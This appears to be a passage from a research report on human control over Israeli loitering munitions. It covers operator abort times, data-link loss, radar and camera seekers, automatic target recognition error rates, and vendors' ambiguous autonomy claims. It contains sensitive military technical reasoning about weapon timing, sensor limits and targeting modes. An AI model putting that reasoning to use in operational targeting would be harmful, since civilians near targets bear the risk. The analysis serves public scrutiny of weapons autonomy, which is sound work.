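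These results fit SIPRI's statement that an operator can abort until a few seconds before impact, but that statement gives little idea of how much time the operator has. An operator who attacks from 3,000 feet has about five seconds in which a change on the ground can still affect the attack, compared with more than half a minute from the maximum altitude.

The dive will take less time if gravity accelerates the munition beyond 225 knots. A shallower dive will take longer. At 30 degrees the path is twice as long as in a vertical dive, so a dive from 15,000 feet would last 79 seconds. The delays and the turning limit are guesses, and a satellite link or a tired operator could easily add another second or two of delay.

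In a longer dive, the operator has the most time to decide when the munition is far away and the picture has the least detail. As Harop gets closer, the camera may show that the figures around a truck are children, but by then there may be only a few seconds left. Starting the dive lower would give the operator a better view before committing to the attack but less time to abort it. A careful operator could first fly Harop past the target for a close look and then climb again, but this could alert the target or get the munition shot down.

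### If the data link fails

The Aviationist gives the range of Harop's two-way link as about 200 kilometres. If the signal travels directly between the control shelter and the munition, the curvature of the Earth limits it. A common approximation for the radio horizon over smooth ground is

d ≈ 4.12 × √h,

where d is the distance in kilometres and h is the height of the aircraft in metres. At 200 kilometres, the munition must stay above about 2,360 metres, or 7,700 feet, to remain in contact. In a vertical dive at 225 knots it would drop below that height 20 seconds before impact, and the operator could no longer abort. At 100 kilometres, the gap shrinks to about five seconds.

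A relay or a satellite would solve this. Flight International's early description of Harop includes a satellite link, and The Aviationist mentions that ships lack the relays that can pass on the signal over land. Whether an operator can abort at the last moment at full range therefore depends on the communications equipment the customer has bought and set up.

IAI's literature is confusing about jamming. According to its *HAROP Long Range Loitering Munition* (2025), the weapon "overcomes challenges in communication with its immunity to GNSS jamming". Satellite navigation systems such as GPS, known collectively as GNSS, tell an aircraft where it is but do not carry its video or the operator's commands. A Harop that is immune to GNSS jamming could therefore have an exact position fix and still be cut off from its operator. Bode and Watts note that an operator can steer some munitions by camera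 when satellite navigation fails. IAI does not explain whether Harop's immunity works this way, but if it does, the data link would be more important.

IAI has not made public what Harop does when it loses the link. The company's brochure and product page do not cover the subject, nor does The Aviationist's account. The munition might circle until contact returns, fly to a safe area and destroy itself, or continue an attack that has already begun.

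If the link to the operator drops after the operator has picked a target and Harop is tracking it, the munition could finish the attack on its own. A person would still have chosen the target, but nobody could stop the dive. If the link drops before the operator picks a target, Harop could attack only if it had software to find one in the camera picture.

Scharre writes that militaries will face this choice with any uncrewed weapon whose communications may be jammed. A weapon that continues only to targets a person has already selected works much like a cruise missile. If its owners let it look for new targets while it is out of contact, it becomes an autonomous weapon. IAI's phrase "man-in-the-loop attack" suggests that the Harop does not look for new targets by itself. This is an inference from advertising, and a customer would need to know the actual setting.

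### Can approval become a formality?

Bode and Watts worry that operators may keep approving attacks while exercising less judgement. They argue that automation often leaves operators with less to do but makes the remaining work harder, because they have to understand how the system will behave and where it is likely to fail. One person may also have to watch several weapons. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that a single operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once in a coordinated attack. If a target appears only briefly, the operator may have almost no time to think.

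Some of this applies to Harop. Its operator may be responsible for several munitions, and IAI advertises it for use against time-critical targets. An operator who has been watching a screen for hours might see, through haze, a lorry carrying something long under a tarpaulin and about to enter a tunnel. The operator can attack now or probably lose it. A person will have chosen either way, but the choice might be little better than a guess. Harop's inability to land adds to the pressure, because an operator who holds back until the fuel is gone has wasted an expensive weapon.

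Defenders of the design can answer that a person still sees and chooses each target, which nobody does with Harpy. According to The Aviationist, the operator also guides only one munition at a time in an attack while the others circle. This demands much less of the operator than ten simultaneous attacks would.

The criticism is most convincing where software proposes a target and a person confirms it, since people under pressure tend to accept what a computer suggests. Bode and Watts describe loitering munitions in general as needing an operator's authorisation for strikes on "system-designated targets". But in IAI's mission description, which they quote, Harop's operator finds the target in the video, so there is no machine suggestion to accept without thinking. Like a pilot or a gunner, a rushed operator can still make a terrible choice.

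The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots, has proposed a minimum standard for an operator's control of an attack. The operator must be fully aware of the target area, think actively with enough time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. Scharre objects that, read strictly, this standard would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. Harop compares well with ordinary artillery, whose crews may never see their target and cannot recall a shell.

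Existing weapons may be too low a standard, however, and the critics are right that the phrase "human in the loop" guarantees very little about the quality of a decision. But they have not shown that control over Harop is nominal in practice. That would require knowing how many munitions an operator usually watches, how long operators look at a target before attacking and how often they abort. Armies do not publish these figures, and Bode and Watts ask governments to release more about operator training and how much control operators actually have. They also want states to keep real-time human assessment of each target as the standard, so they presumably think it still has some value.

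### Does Harop also home in on radars?

Several sources say Harop can also attack without an operator. In 2017, SIPRI listed it as one of only four operational loitering munitions that could find, track and attack targets fully autonomously after launch. SIPRI described a human-in-the-loop mode for targets such as armoured vehicles and a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), in which Harop switches on an anti-radar seeker.

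The trade website Airforce Technology lists an "anti-radar homing system" for Harop in addition to the camera. Watts and Bode quote analysts who describe Harop as homing in on radar emitters by itself, although their catalogue entry lists only electro-optical and infrared cameras as sensors.

IAI's descriptions suggest otherwise. Its brochure lists only an EO/IR seeker. In one sentence of its 2017 press release, IAI called Harpy an autonomous anti-radiation munition and Harop an EO/IR-guided, man-in-the-loop one. The Aviationist also describes a change from a radar sensor to a camera.

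In June 2026, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that IAI had given the technology company Palladyne AI an exclusive licence to build Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy in the United States. Palladyne AI lists a passive anti-radiation seeker for Harpy, "EO/IR + MITL" for Harop, and both kinds of seeker for Mini Harpy. Palladyne AI's *Aerospace & Defense* calls Mini Harpy the only loitering munition in the world with both. That claim may be wrong, since Watts and Bode list both sensors for Taiwan's Chien Hsiang. Still, a company licensed to sell all three IAI weapons would be unlikely to make it if Harop also had both seekers.

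The mistake could have arisen because IAI developed a Harpy with both sensors, and people sometimes call Harop "Harpy 2". Harop also attacks air defences, so it is natural to assume that it finds them the way Harpy does. SIPRI cites two defence news websites and a reference site for the claim that Harop has two modes, and one of the three pages is about Harpy.

The Harop that IAI now sells almost certainly has no radar seeker. An early batch or a special order may have had one, but no published IAI description supports this. SIPRI's claim of full autonomy depends on the seeker, because the autonomous mode it describes hunts radars. Without the seeker, Harop could select its own targets only by recognising them in the camera picture, and SIPRI does not describe such an attack mode.

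### "Locate and identify"

IAI has caused some of the confusion itself. In its 2025 brochure, the company writes that Harop uses its camera to seek targets, "locate and identify them, plan an attack route", and then pursue the strike. Because "HAROP" is the grammatical subject throughout, a reader would naturally conclude that the munition recognises its own targets.

IAI's older website text, quoted by Bode and Watts, says the operator "uses the video image to select a target". This is compatible with the brochure if "HAROP" there means the whole system, including the shelter and the person inside it. The brochure's next paragraph does mention human-in-the-loop supervision. On the current product page, however, IAI repeats the sentence about locating and identifying without mentioning an operator.

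Alternatively, IAI may since have added software that recognises targets, which would make the new wording literally true. The product page also advertises "detection, recognition, acquisition and attack", but these words could equally describe what an operator does with a good camera. IAI gives no details of any such software for Harop, such as which objects it can recognise or whether it may start an attack. The advertising wording alone is not enough to overturn the company's own step-by-step account.

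In their joint press release announcing the American licence, Palladyne AI and IAI described Harpy and Harop together as "designed for autonomous operation, searching for and engaging hostile targets". This is a fair description of Harpy, but it leaves out the operator who chooses Harop's target. Trade reports, such as Chomsky's *Palladyne AI and IAI partner to manufacture and market combat-proven loitering munitions*, repeated the description.

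It then reached a database of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. An AI-generated summary there, OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026), calls all three weapons autonomous and "capable of independent target identification and engagement", and does not mention Harop's operator. Yet the licensee's product page, Palladyne AI's *HAROP Long Range Loitering Munition*, says under the heading "Human Control" that people supervise the weapon and can abort its attack.

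The American version may eventually differ from the Israeli one. Breaking Defense reports that Palladyne plans to add its AI swarming software to the weapons and enter them in a US Army competition for a long-range precision munition. Palladyne also lists "autonomous collaborative strike" among the roles for which Harop is best suited. Swarming software might only keep several munitions from colliding and spread them over a search area. It might also decide which munition attacks which target, a job that IAI's plan of 2000 gave to a ground station or an aircraft. People would still select the targets as long as an operator had already approved every target on the list and the software could not add others.

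## Mini Harpy: two seekers and optional full autonomy

Mini Harpy, which IAI announced in February 2019 just before an air show in Bangalore, combines the kinds of seeker used on Harpy and Harop in a smaller aircraft. Harpy's seeker searches a wide area but doesn't show anyone what is beside the radar, while Harop's camera shows its operator only a small patch of ground at a time. The Aviationist describes Mini Harpy as an enlarged Green Dragon, IAI's camera-guided munition for small ground units, with a radar sensor added.

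Mini Harpy has a quiet electric motor and launches from a canister on a truck or ship. IAI has also provided for launch from helicopters. Naval News' *DSEI 2021* (2021) presents it as a weapon for navies in confrontations short of war, where an anti-ship missile would be too strong a response and an autocannon would lack the range.

IAI sells the Mini Harpy with a human in the loop and offers full autonomy as an option. The company has not publicly explained whether that option covers both seekers or only the one that homes on radars.

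### The radar seeker points the camera

*Loitering Munitions*, an IAI-sponsored article in Naval News, explains how the seekers work together. The anti-radiation seeker covers the entire hemisphere, and when it detects a transmission, it can turn the camera towards the source. Without that cue, the operator has to search with the camera's narrow view, as if "through a straw".

A rough calculation gives an idea of how narrow the straw is. Suppose the camera has a 20-degree field of view, the same guess as for Harop. One picture then covers

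1 − cos 10° ≈ 0.015,

or about one sixty-sixth of a hemisphere. At five seconds per picture, an operator would need at least five and a half minutes to look everywhere once. A sensible operator would skip most of the distant ground near the horizon, but a radar that transmits for ten seconds could still easily be silent again before the camera reached it. With a cue, the camera turns once.

The cue gives the radar's direction but not its position. If the seeker is off by two degrees (IAI does not publish the real figure), the centre of the picture will be about 175 metres from a radar five kilometres away. The picture is about 1,760 metres wide at that distance, so the radar should still be in it. The operator can then zoom in and check what is nearby before approving an attack.

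According to Army Recognition's *AUSA 2025* (2025), the operator can also use the camera after the radar goes silent, either to find the radar or to attack the battery's launchers and support vehicles instead.

This weakens one argument for leaving out the operator. At the launch, Boaz Levy, then head of IAI's missile division, said the weapon was meant for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. An operator who had to approve each Harpy attack would have to do so within those seconds or risk losing the target. Mini Harpy needs those seconds only to turn its camera toward the radar. The operator can then study the radar until it moves, and even a mobile battery usually takes some minutes to pack up and leave.

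In *IAI to Deliver Long Range Loitering Munitions*, Wylie (2023) reports IAI's claim that the combined seeker allows "detection and attack in severe weather conditions". Cloud blocks a camera but has little effect on most radar signals. Flying below the cloud may restore the picture. If it doesn't, the operator has to approve the attack on the radar signal alone or abandon it, so some of the advertised bad-weather attacks would probably be on targets that nobody had seen.

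### One hour or two?

IAI's published figures for Mini Harpy vary, most of all for endurance. The launch announcement (IAI, 2019) gives the longest endurance, and a September 2025 brochure, *MINI HARPY* (IAI, 2025), gives the shortest. Palladyne AI, the American licensee, gives a range that covers both.

| Source | Endurance | Weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAI, launch announcement, 2019 | 2 hours | 45 kg | About 8 kg |
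| Naval News, sponsored article, undated | About 1.5 hours | 50 kg | 7 kg |
| IAI, current product page | At least 80 minutes | 50 kg | 7 kg |
| IAI, brochure, September 2025 | 1 hour | 50 kg | 7 kg |
| Palladyne AI, partnership page | 1–2 hours | Not given | 7–8 kg |

All five give a range of about 100 kilometres. The extra five kilograms may explain part of the drop in endurance, or IAI may have measured endurance under different conditions.

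The difference matters most at long range. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021) gives a loitering speed of 55 to 85 knots and a top speed of 200 knots. At 85 knots, Mini Harpy needs 38 minutes to fly 100 kilometres, which leaves 22 minutes to search if its endurance is one hour, or 82 minutes if it is two. Flying out faster would drain the battery sooner.

Mini Harpy spends much less time in the air than Harpy. Even with no operator, its warhead would go off within an hour or two of launch, compared with up to nine hours for Harpy. This partly answers Bode and Watts's objection that a planner's knowledge goes out of date during a long search, but a bus could still park beside a radar within a minute.

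### Four ways to run an attack

Going by the published descriptions, the Mini Harpy can operate in at least four modes. IAI does not list them together and may use different names for them.

| Mode | Who picks the individual target? | What information do they have? | When is the choice? | Who can still stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar homing without approval | The munition | A signal and its direction | In flight, once a radar transmits | No operator; perhaps the radar crew, by switching off |
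| Radar homing under supervision | The munition | A signal and its direction; the supervisor may also have a picture | In flight, once a radar transmits | The operator, if the data link works; perhaps the radar crew |
| Radar cue, then visual approval | The operator, from what the seeker has found | A signal, its direction and a camera picture | In flight, after the operator has looked | The operator, by refusing approval or by aborting |
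| Camera search | The operator | A camera picture | In flight, after the operator has found something | The operator, by aborting |

When Mini Harpy homes on a radar without operator approval, it uses the same method as the larger Harpy. It presumably needs the same kind of emitter library, although IAI's advertising for Mini Harpy does not mention one.

The Aviationist describes the supervised version as having a human on the loop: the munition targets a transmitting radar on its own, but the operator keeps control and can abort until the last moment. It is less clear what the operator sees in the meantime. If the camera is on the target, the operator could notice civilians and abort. Otherwise, the operator would need some other reason to abort, such as a radio call from a friendly unit that has just switched on its own radar.

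Kayser describes Mini Harpy's normal use as requiring visual approval, meaning a person watching a video feed must approve the strike before the dive. But the worry that operators may accept whatever a computer suggests applies more to Mini Harpy than to Harop, because the seeker has already pointed the camera at something. An operator who expects to see a radar may assume that the vehicle in the middle of the picture is the source of the signal. If the cue is off by 175 metres, the radar could be a different vehicle or be behind a building.

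A camera search works like Harop's and has the same weakness: the operator may spend the whole flight looking in the wrong places.

The crew could presumably combine these modes, for example by searching with the camera while the other seeker monitors for radar signals. IAI does not explain who sets the mode, whether an operator can change it after launch, or what happens if the data link fails. If the munition then switched from visual approval to radar homing, it could attack without an operator's approval, and the operator would be unable to stop it.

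### Aborting and attacking again

IAI advertises an "Abort and re-attack capability" for Mini Harpy. According to The Aviationist, the operator breaks off the dive, and the munition pulls up and returns to its orbit for another attempt. As with Harop, the operator has little time to do this, because a vertical dive from 1,500 metres at the top speed of 200 knots would last about 15 seconds.

The phrase "abort and re-attack" does not by itself establish that anyone is supervising, because it would also describe Harpy's ability to break off automatically when a signal disappears and attack again when one returns.

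In the supervised mode, the munition could also resume an attack that the operator has aborted. If an operator stops a dive because an ambulance has pulled up beside the radar, the radar is still transmitting a matching signal, so the munition could select it again as soon as it is back in orbit. The operator would need some way to exclude that radar or turn off radar homing. A well-designed control station would surely have one, but IAI does not describe it.

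The second seeker may also prevent a radar crew from stopping an attack by switching off the radar. If Mini Harpy's camera is already tracking the radar, the dive could continue after the signal stops. Army Recognition says an operator handles the change from one seeker to the other. IAI has also not disclosed whether software can make that change alone.

### From "control up to the last moment" to "automatic search and engagement"

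In a 2019 announcement, IAI promised operators "control up to the last moment", including the power to stop an attack at any stage. It described the munition as waiting until it detects a threat, then locking on and attacking, and did not say that a person must approve the attack first. Janes reported "man-in-the-loop electro-optical guidance" combined with the ability to lock on to radars, but did not say that the radar attack also needed a person's approval.

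The current product page lists "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option", which is ambiguous. Full autonomy might be an extra that customers pay for, in which case some Mini Harpys would lack it, or every munition might have both modes, with the crew choosing one for each mission.

Kayser cites the product page, as viewed in October 2021, for the full-autonomy option, so IAI was advertising it less than three years after the launch. A reader who compares only the 2019 announcement with today's page might wrongly think that IAI removed the operator recently.

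The September 2025 brochure advertises "automatic search and engagement" of targets "of all types", moving or stationary, but does not contain the word "autonomous". It also lists "'Man in the Loop' to avoid collateral damage" as a highlight. By IAI's reasoning, the person is there to protect bystanders, so a crew that chooses full autonomy gives up some of that protection.

These texts don't clearly show a steady move towards autonomy. The 2019 announcement was already compatible with a munition that attacks radars unless someone stops it, and the newest text still advertises a human in the loop. However, the product page and the 2025 brochure both omit the earlier promise that an operator has control up to the last moment, though they keep the ability to abort and re-attack.

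### Does full autonomy include the camera?

The Aviationist reported in January 2022 that Mini Harpy can target fully autonomously when it uses its anti-radiation seeker against transmitting targets, but has an operator in the loop when it uses its camera against targets that do not transmit. On this narrow reading, Mini Harpy combines Harpy's autonomy with Harop's operator control in one small airframe, and a person still selects every non-transmitting target, such as a tank or truck.

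On the wide reading, software can also find a target in the camera picture and attack it without approval. This would be a much bigger step, because recognising a vehicle in an image is harder than matching a radar signal.

The 2025 brochure is the strongest evidence for the wide reading. It describes a weapon that automatically engages targets "of all types", and some of these, such as parked tanks, do not transmit like a radar, so the weapon would have to find them by camera. The sentence just before that description covers both seekers and "emitting and non-emitting targets". The product page also offers full autonomy without limiting it to one seeker, and IAI has had several years since The Aviationist's article to add recognition software.

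The date of The Aviationist's article supports the narrow reading. IAI helped with the article and was already offering full autonomy on its website three months earlier, so The Aviationist is probably describing the same option. The brochure also says that Mini Harpy "combines the advantages of HAROP and HARPY". IAI's *MSL HARPY NG Brochure* (2025), from the following month, calls Harpy "fully autonomous", while the Harop brochure from the same month lists "Man-in-the-loop attack". The simplest combination of the two is autonomy for the radar seeker and an operator for the camera.

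"Automatic search and engagement" may also mean less than it seems to. The search could be a camera sweeping back and forth while a person watches, and the engagement could be tracking and diving at a target that a person has chosen, which Harop already does. "Of all types" can hardly be literally true, because recognition software needs some list of things it can recognise. IAI mentions no such list for Mini Harpy, though it might well keep one secret.

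An intermediate possibility is that the radar seeker might find a target and a camera tracker might then lock on to whatever is at the source of the signal, so that the munition could finish the attack after the radar goes silent. The camera would work without an operator, but the software would not have to recognize a radar. It would only have to follow the same patch of the image. This would fit the claim, repeated by Wylie, that targets find it "very difficult" to avoid detection and destruction.

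The narrow reading seems more likely for the weapon as IAI offered it in 2022. The evidence is weaker for the current version, because it consists mainly of one vague sentence in a brochure and an article that is almost five years old. IAI could have extended the option without describing the change.

An operator's manual would probably resolve the question, because it would have to list the modes the crew can choose with each seeker and explain what happens if they do nothing. A software specification listing object classes for the camera would be nearly as useful if it also specified whether a match can start an attack or only marks the object on the operator's screen.

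A buyer could also test it by putting a vehicle with no transmitter in the search area, selecting full autonomy, cutting the data link after launch and seeing whether the munition dives. A dive would confirm the wide reading, but the absence of one would be less conclusive, because the software might recognise other vehicles but not that one. Replacing the vehicle with a radar that transmits briefly and then goes silent would test the possibility in between. In a separate run, with the data link working and the munition in man-in-the-loop mode, the operator would deliberately do nothing. If the munition attacked anyway, the operator would really be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

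### How PAX read the weapon

PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has assessed Mini Harpy twice. Slijper (2019) argued in *Slippery Slope* that loitering munitions in particular "risk crossing the line into lethal autonomous weapons", and used Mini Harpy and the Turkish Kargu as examples.

For Mini Harpy, Slijper's summary relies on Levy's remark that the weapon waits for a target to appear and then "attacks and destroys the hostile threat within seconds". This is weak evidence of autonomy because Levy was describing the weapon's speed, and an attack can take seconds after an operator has approved it. Slijper also quotes IAI's promise of control up to the last moment, but only in the body of the study.

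PAX put IAI in its "high concern" group, along with 29 of the other 49 arms makers it surveyed. The group consisted of companies that worked on increasingly autonomous weapons, did not appear to have a policy on them and did not respond to the survey in a meaningful way. The rating therefore reflects IAI's silence as much as its products. It is fair to criticise that silence, since the company could clear up most of the uncertainty about Mini Harpy in a paragraph.

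Two years later, Kayser had the product page to work with and concluded more cautiously that it was "unclear what the fully autonomous mode would entail", but that the weapon would most likely detect and attack a target without human approval. That seems right, and it is true on either reading of the option because Kayser does not specify which seeker would be in use.

Kayser claims only that many of the ten weapons and technologies in the study could be set up to work as autonomous weapons, not that all of them are. Kayser also warns that some makers use autonomy as a selling point while others stress human decisions; IAI does both in the same bullet point.

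### What the American licence adds

Under the June 2026 agreement, Palladyne AI will adapt the three munitions to American requirements and make components in the United States, while IAI supplies engineering support and key subsystems. Palladyne AI's announcement (2026) adds "Counter-UAS arrays", which armies use against drones, to the targets listed for Mini Harpy.

*Mini HARPY*, from the licensee Palladyne AI, copies IAI's line about man-in-the-loop or fully autonomous operation almost word for word. A summary on Palladyne AI's *Aerospace & Defense* is slightly more informative because it offers "fully autonomous or man-in-the-loop precision engagement". "Engagement" means the attack, whereas IAI's "operation" could conceivably mean only flying and searching. The summary doesn't specify which seeker would be used for the engagement.

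The June announcement also mentions "human-on-the-loop decision-making", but this phrase describes Palladyne's AI products in general, not Mini Harpy specifically.

The more important change could come from SwarmOS, Palladyne's software for coordinating groups of drones. In Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026), Palladyne's chief executive, Ben Wolff, says the software would let the munitions share sensor data with each other, with other aircraft and with ground vehicles. It could run on the existing hardware of Harpy and Harop, but Wolff does not mention Mini Harpy's hardware in the article.

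Sharing could make the radar cue much better. One seeker gives only a direction, but the directions from two munitions some kilometres apart cross at the radar. An operator would then be less likely to mistake a neighbouring vehicle for the radar. With the same data, a munition could also attack a radar that its own seeker had never detected. Palladyne has not described the settings that determine whether a person would have to approve that attack.

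In an August call with investors (Palladyne AI, 2026), Wolff defined true collaborative autonomy as machines working together and adapting without pre-programming, a constant connection or "human direction and intervention". Wolff said most other companies use the term for actions that people have programmed well in advance. Palladyne AI advertises Harpy as "fully autonomous", but Harpy would hardly meet Wolff's standard, since people load its search area and radar signatures before launch.

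Wolff also told investors that with SwarmOS an operator defines the mission and the machines respond to what happens around them. "Defining the mission" could mean approving each target, or specifying only an area and a type of target. The company intends to add SwarmOS to IAI's weapons "where appropriate", and has not announced any change to who approves an attack.

Wolff expects the first American Mini Harpys about 18 months after a clear sign of government demand and the start of work on production, which means early 2028 at best. Mini Harpy may not suit the first competition Palladyne is aiming for, because the US Army asked for a range of more than 100 kilometres and IAI advertises 100. Palladyne instead recommends Mini Harpy for army brigades and the Marines.

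## Automatic target recognition in SkyStriker, Hero-120 and Orbiter 1K

IAI has not said whether Mini Harpy can find a tank in a camera image and attack it without approval. Other Israeli makers write more openly about recognition software, but they describe very different products in nearly the same words. Three of their munitions, Elbit Systems' SkyStriker, UVision's Hero-120 and Aeronautics' Orbiter 1K, each carry a day and thermal camera and a smaller warhead than Harop's.

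### From pixels to a target

In automatic target recognition, the software first detects possible objects of interest in each video frame and draws a box around each one. It then classifies what is in each box, for example as a tank or a lorry, and attaches a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means that the software is right nine times out of ten only if the developers have checked its scores against real results and adjusted them.

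Someone also has to set a threshold below which the software ignores a match. With a lower threshold, it will find more of the tanks but also mistake more tractors for tanks.

Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next, so the software treats a moving lorry as one object. This does not require identifying the object. To attack, the munition also needs the object's position on the ground, which a flat picture does not directly show. Scaleout, a company that sells software for drones, describes a module that converts the boxes into positions. In its more complex setups, the software then sends the highest-priority target to the program that steers the approach.

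SIPRI traces recognition software back to the 1970s. The early software compared objects with a stored signature for each type of target, such as a tank's shape and height. Newer software learns from large numbers of labelled pictures instead. In 2017, SIPRI found that developers of target recognition were still using machine learning only in experiments, partly because nobody could be sure how a trained system would react to unfamiliar pictures. Makers now advertise AI in munitions they sell.

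### Why a tank is harder to recognise than a radar

A tank is harder to recognize automatically than a radar, which has to transmit to work. A tank can sit still under a tree, and light, mud and camouflage all change how it looks. A thermal camera can pick out a hot engine, but a tank that has been parked all night may be almost as cold as the ground. Its crew can also set up an inflatable decoy nearby.

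All of these problems get worse with distance. If the camera has the same hypothetical 20-degree field of view as before and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 92 centimetres at five kilometres, so a seven-metre tank is fewer than eight pixels long. At one kilometre, the tank is about 38 pixels long. Zooming in puts more pixels on the tank but reduces the area the camera can see.

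Some mistakes would remain even if the software classified every object correctly. Armies and builders often drive the same model of pickup, so correctly identifying a pickup may give no reason to attack it. The software could also correctly label a burnt-out tank as a tank, although it is no longer a threat. SIPRI also pointed out that recognition software could not judge whether civilians were near a target or whether a soldier was wounded and out of the fight.

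Citing a 2011 review, SIPRI reported in 2017 that automatic target recognition software worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rose significantly in bad weather or clutter. The finding is too old to show the error rates of current software. SIPRI also blamed slow progress on a shortage of training images, many of which were secret. Developers may have solved much of that problem since, but vehicles can still be hidden by rain and trees.

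### Four products with similar names

"Automatic target recognition", "AI tracker" and "autonomous strike" can each describe several of the products below.

| Product | What the software does | What the operator does | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a lock | Follows an object and guides the dive | Picks the object and orders the attack | The operator |
| Highlighting | Marks everything that might be a target | Looks at the marks and picks one, or none | The operator |
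| Recommending | Ranks the candidates and proposes one | Accepts the proposal, rejects it or picks another | The operator |
| Attacking without approval | Picks an object and starts the dive | Nothing, or supervises and can abort | The munition |

Only the last product moves target selection from the operator to the machine. A recommendation can still strongly influence the operator, who has to compare 20 vehicles if the system marks them all but may never look at the other 19 if it proposes only one.

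Little technical change may be needed to turn a munition that recommends targets into one that attacks them on its own. The same software could find and rank the vehicles in both cases, and the only difference would be whether the munition waits for an operator to press a button. A video of software correctly marking tanks is therefore evidence that it recognizes targets well, but does not show who decides to attack.

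### A thousand vehicles and ten targets

An example with invented numbers shows why the button matters. Suppose a munition's camera passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military targets. The software detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. On average, it will produce

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct detections

and

990 × 0.02 = 19.8 false ones.

Only 9.5 of the 29.3 detections, or about 32%, are correct, even though the maker could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 95%. Ordinary vehicles outnumber targets by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false detections.

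This could still be a useful product with an operator, who would have about 29 vehicles to inspect instead of 1,000. If the operator approves every real target among them and mistakenly approves one in ten of the false ones, the result is 9.5 correct attacks and about two wrong ones. Without an operator, a force with enough munitions would attack all 29 vehicles, including about 20 that were not targets. An operator who approved every mark would do no better, because the operator improves the result only by rejecting marks.

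A defender of autonomous attack could reply that nobody would sell a weapon with such a low threshold. Suppose a stricter setting finds only 70% of the targets but wrongly flags just 0.1% of the other vehicles. It would make seven correct detections and about one false one, but it would miss three targets instead of an average of 0.5. The mix of vehicles matters just as much. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were targets, as might happen near an armoured column, the original software would make 475 correct detections and 10 false ones, so about 98% of its detections would be correct. Whoever chooses the search area therefore greatly affects how often the software's detections are wrong.

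Each vehicle appears in many video frames, so requiring the same classification in several frames would remove some of the errors. It would not help much with a tractor that looks like an armoured car in every frame.

To apply this calculation to a real munition, a buyer would need its detection rate, false-alarm rate and test conditions. The current brochures for the three munitions give none of these.

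### SkyStriker: "fully autonomous", with "operator-designated" targets

Elbit Systems' brochure *SkyStriker* (2025) calls the munition "fully autonomous" and says it can "locate, acquire and strike operator-designated targets". The phrase "operator-designated" qualifies the claim of full autonomy, because it means that a person selects the target. Elbit uses the same wording on its product page, *Tactical Loitering Munitions for Covert and Precise Airstrikes*.

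The brochure also advertises an "automatic strike capability", explaining that SkyStriker navigates by itself while it cruises and loiters, then steers by an electro-optical "lock" on the target. By this description, the automatic part of the strike is holding the lock. The catalogue by Watts and Bode supports this reading. It cites an Elbit promotional video in which an automatic video tracker follows a moving vehicle, and an Elbit official who in 2017 described target selection as dragging an icon across a screen and dropping it.

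Elbit Systems writes in *Flies Like a UAS, Strikes Like a Missile*, an article on its website, that the operator can send SkyStriker back to loitering if civilians appear. According to a 2018 press release that Watts and Bode quote, the operator can do this until two seconds before impact. At the advertised top diving speed of 300 knots, the munition would then be about 310 metres from the target.

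The American version goes further by recommending targets. *SkyStriker Block 4E* (2025), a datasheet from Elbit's US subsidiary, Elbit America, lists "Aided Target Recognition" and "nomination of targets", which means proposing them. The datasheet abbreviates the first phrase to ATR, which more often stands for "automatic target recognition". Zona Militar, a defence news site that covered the new version at a US Army trade show in October 2025, described its software as "AI-based automatic target recognition". Readers of that article could easily conclude that the munition no longer needs human help.

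Elbit America's datasheet lists "autonomous operation" when communications are jammed or poor, which could go beyond recommending targets. As with Harop, this might only mean that the munition tries to restore contact or finishes an attack that an operator has already approved. But it might also mean that the munition can attack a target it has nominated without an operator's approval. The datasheet doesn't specify which, but since it also describes "terminal guidance" towards moving targets, finishing an approved attack seems the most natural reading.

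The datasheet is headed "proposed technical approach", so it describes an offer to a customer rather than a weapon in service. Most of the evidence beyond the advertising concerns the older Block 3. According to Elbit America, that version completed US testing in Utah in April 2021 and has flown 150 operational sorties without GPS, from launch to strike. Those flights are good evidence that it can navigate, but not that it can recognize targets. In *Elbit SkyStriker Loitering Munition Gains Traction in Europe Amid Ukraine War*, Egozi reports that an undisclosed European country bought several hundred SkyStrikers for $95 million and that Elbit has probably delivered them all. A sale of that size makes it likely that SkyStriker works as a weapon, but doesn't show how well its software distinguishes a tank from a tractor.

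### Hero-120: optional recognition

UVision's Hero-120 is an anti-tank munition with a range of up to 60 kilometres. The company's brochure *HERO 120* (October 2025) lists an "AI tracker" that "offers optional ATR capabilities". It also advertises "man-in-the-loop control" for tracking targets and aborting attacks.

The standard weapon keeps its lock on a target. The optional software presumably also highlights or recommends targets, but UVision doesn't explain which it does. *HERO 120* (2025), a brochure issued by the German arms maker Rheinmetall with UVision, says that the weapon has a "man-in-the-loop at all times" and that the operator locks on to the target. It also lists three operating modes: "autonomous (Man-in-the-loop), semi-autonomous, and manual". Since even the autonomous mode has a person in the loop, "autonomous" probably refers to flying.

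UVision makes its boldest claim about a launcher that can fire and manage several Hero-120s at once. The company's announcement, published by ASDNews as *UVisionUSA Unveils Autonomous Multi-Launch Loitering Munition System* (2024), advertises "AI-driven automatic target recognition". Its chief executive, Ran Gozali, says the system can "autonomously decide the engagement of multiple targets" while operators concentrate on strategy. The operators can abort in flight.

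Taken literally, this describes attacking without approval, with a human on the loop. A milder reading is that people approve a list of targets and the software decides which munition attacks which one. The announcement mentions "pre-identified" targets, which fits the milder reading, but also "time-sensitive" ones, which might appear after the list has been approved. Army Technology reports that UVision began working with the company Omnisys in February 2025 on software for planning missions and making the best use of available weapons, which is closer to assigning munitions than to recognising tanks. The two 2025 brochures also describe a person in the loop. The milder reading therefore seems more likely, but Gozali's sentence is the closest the makers of these three munitions come to advertising attacks without approval.

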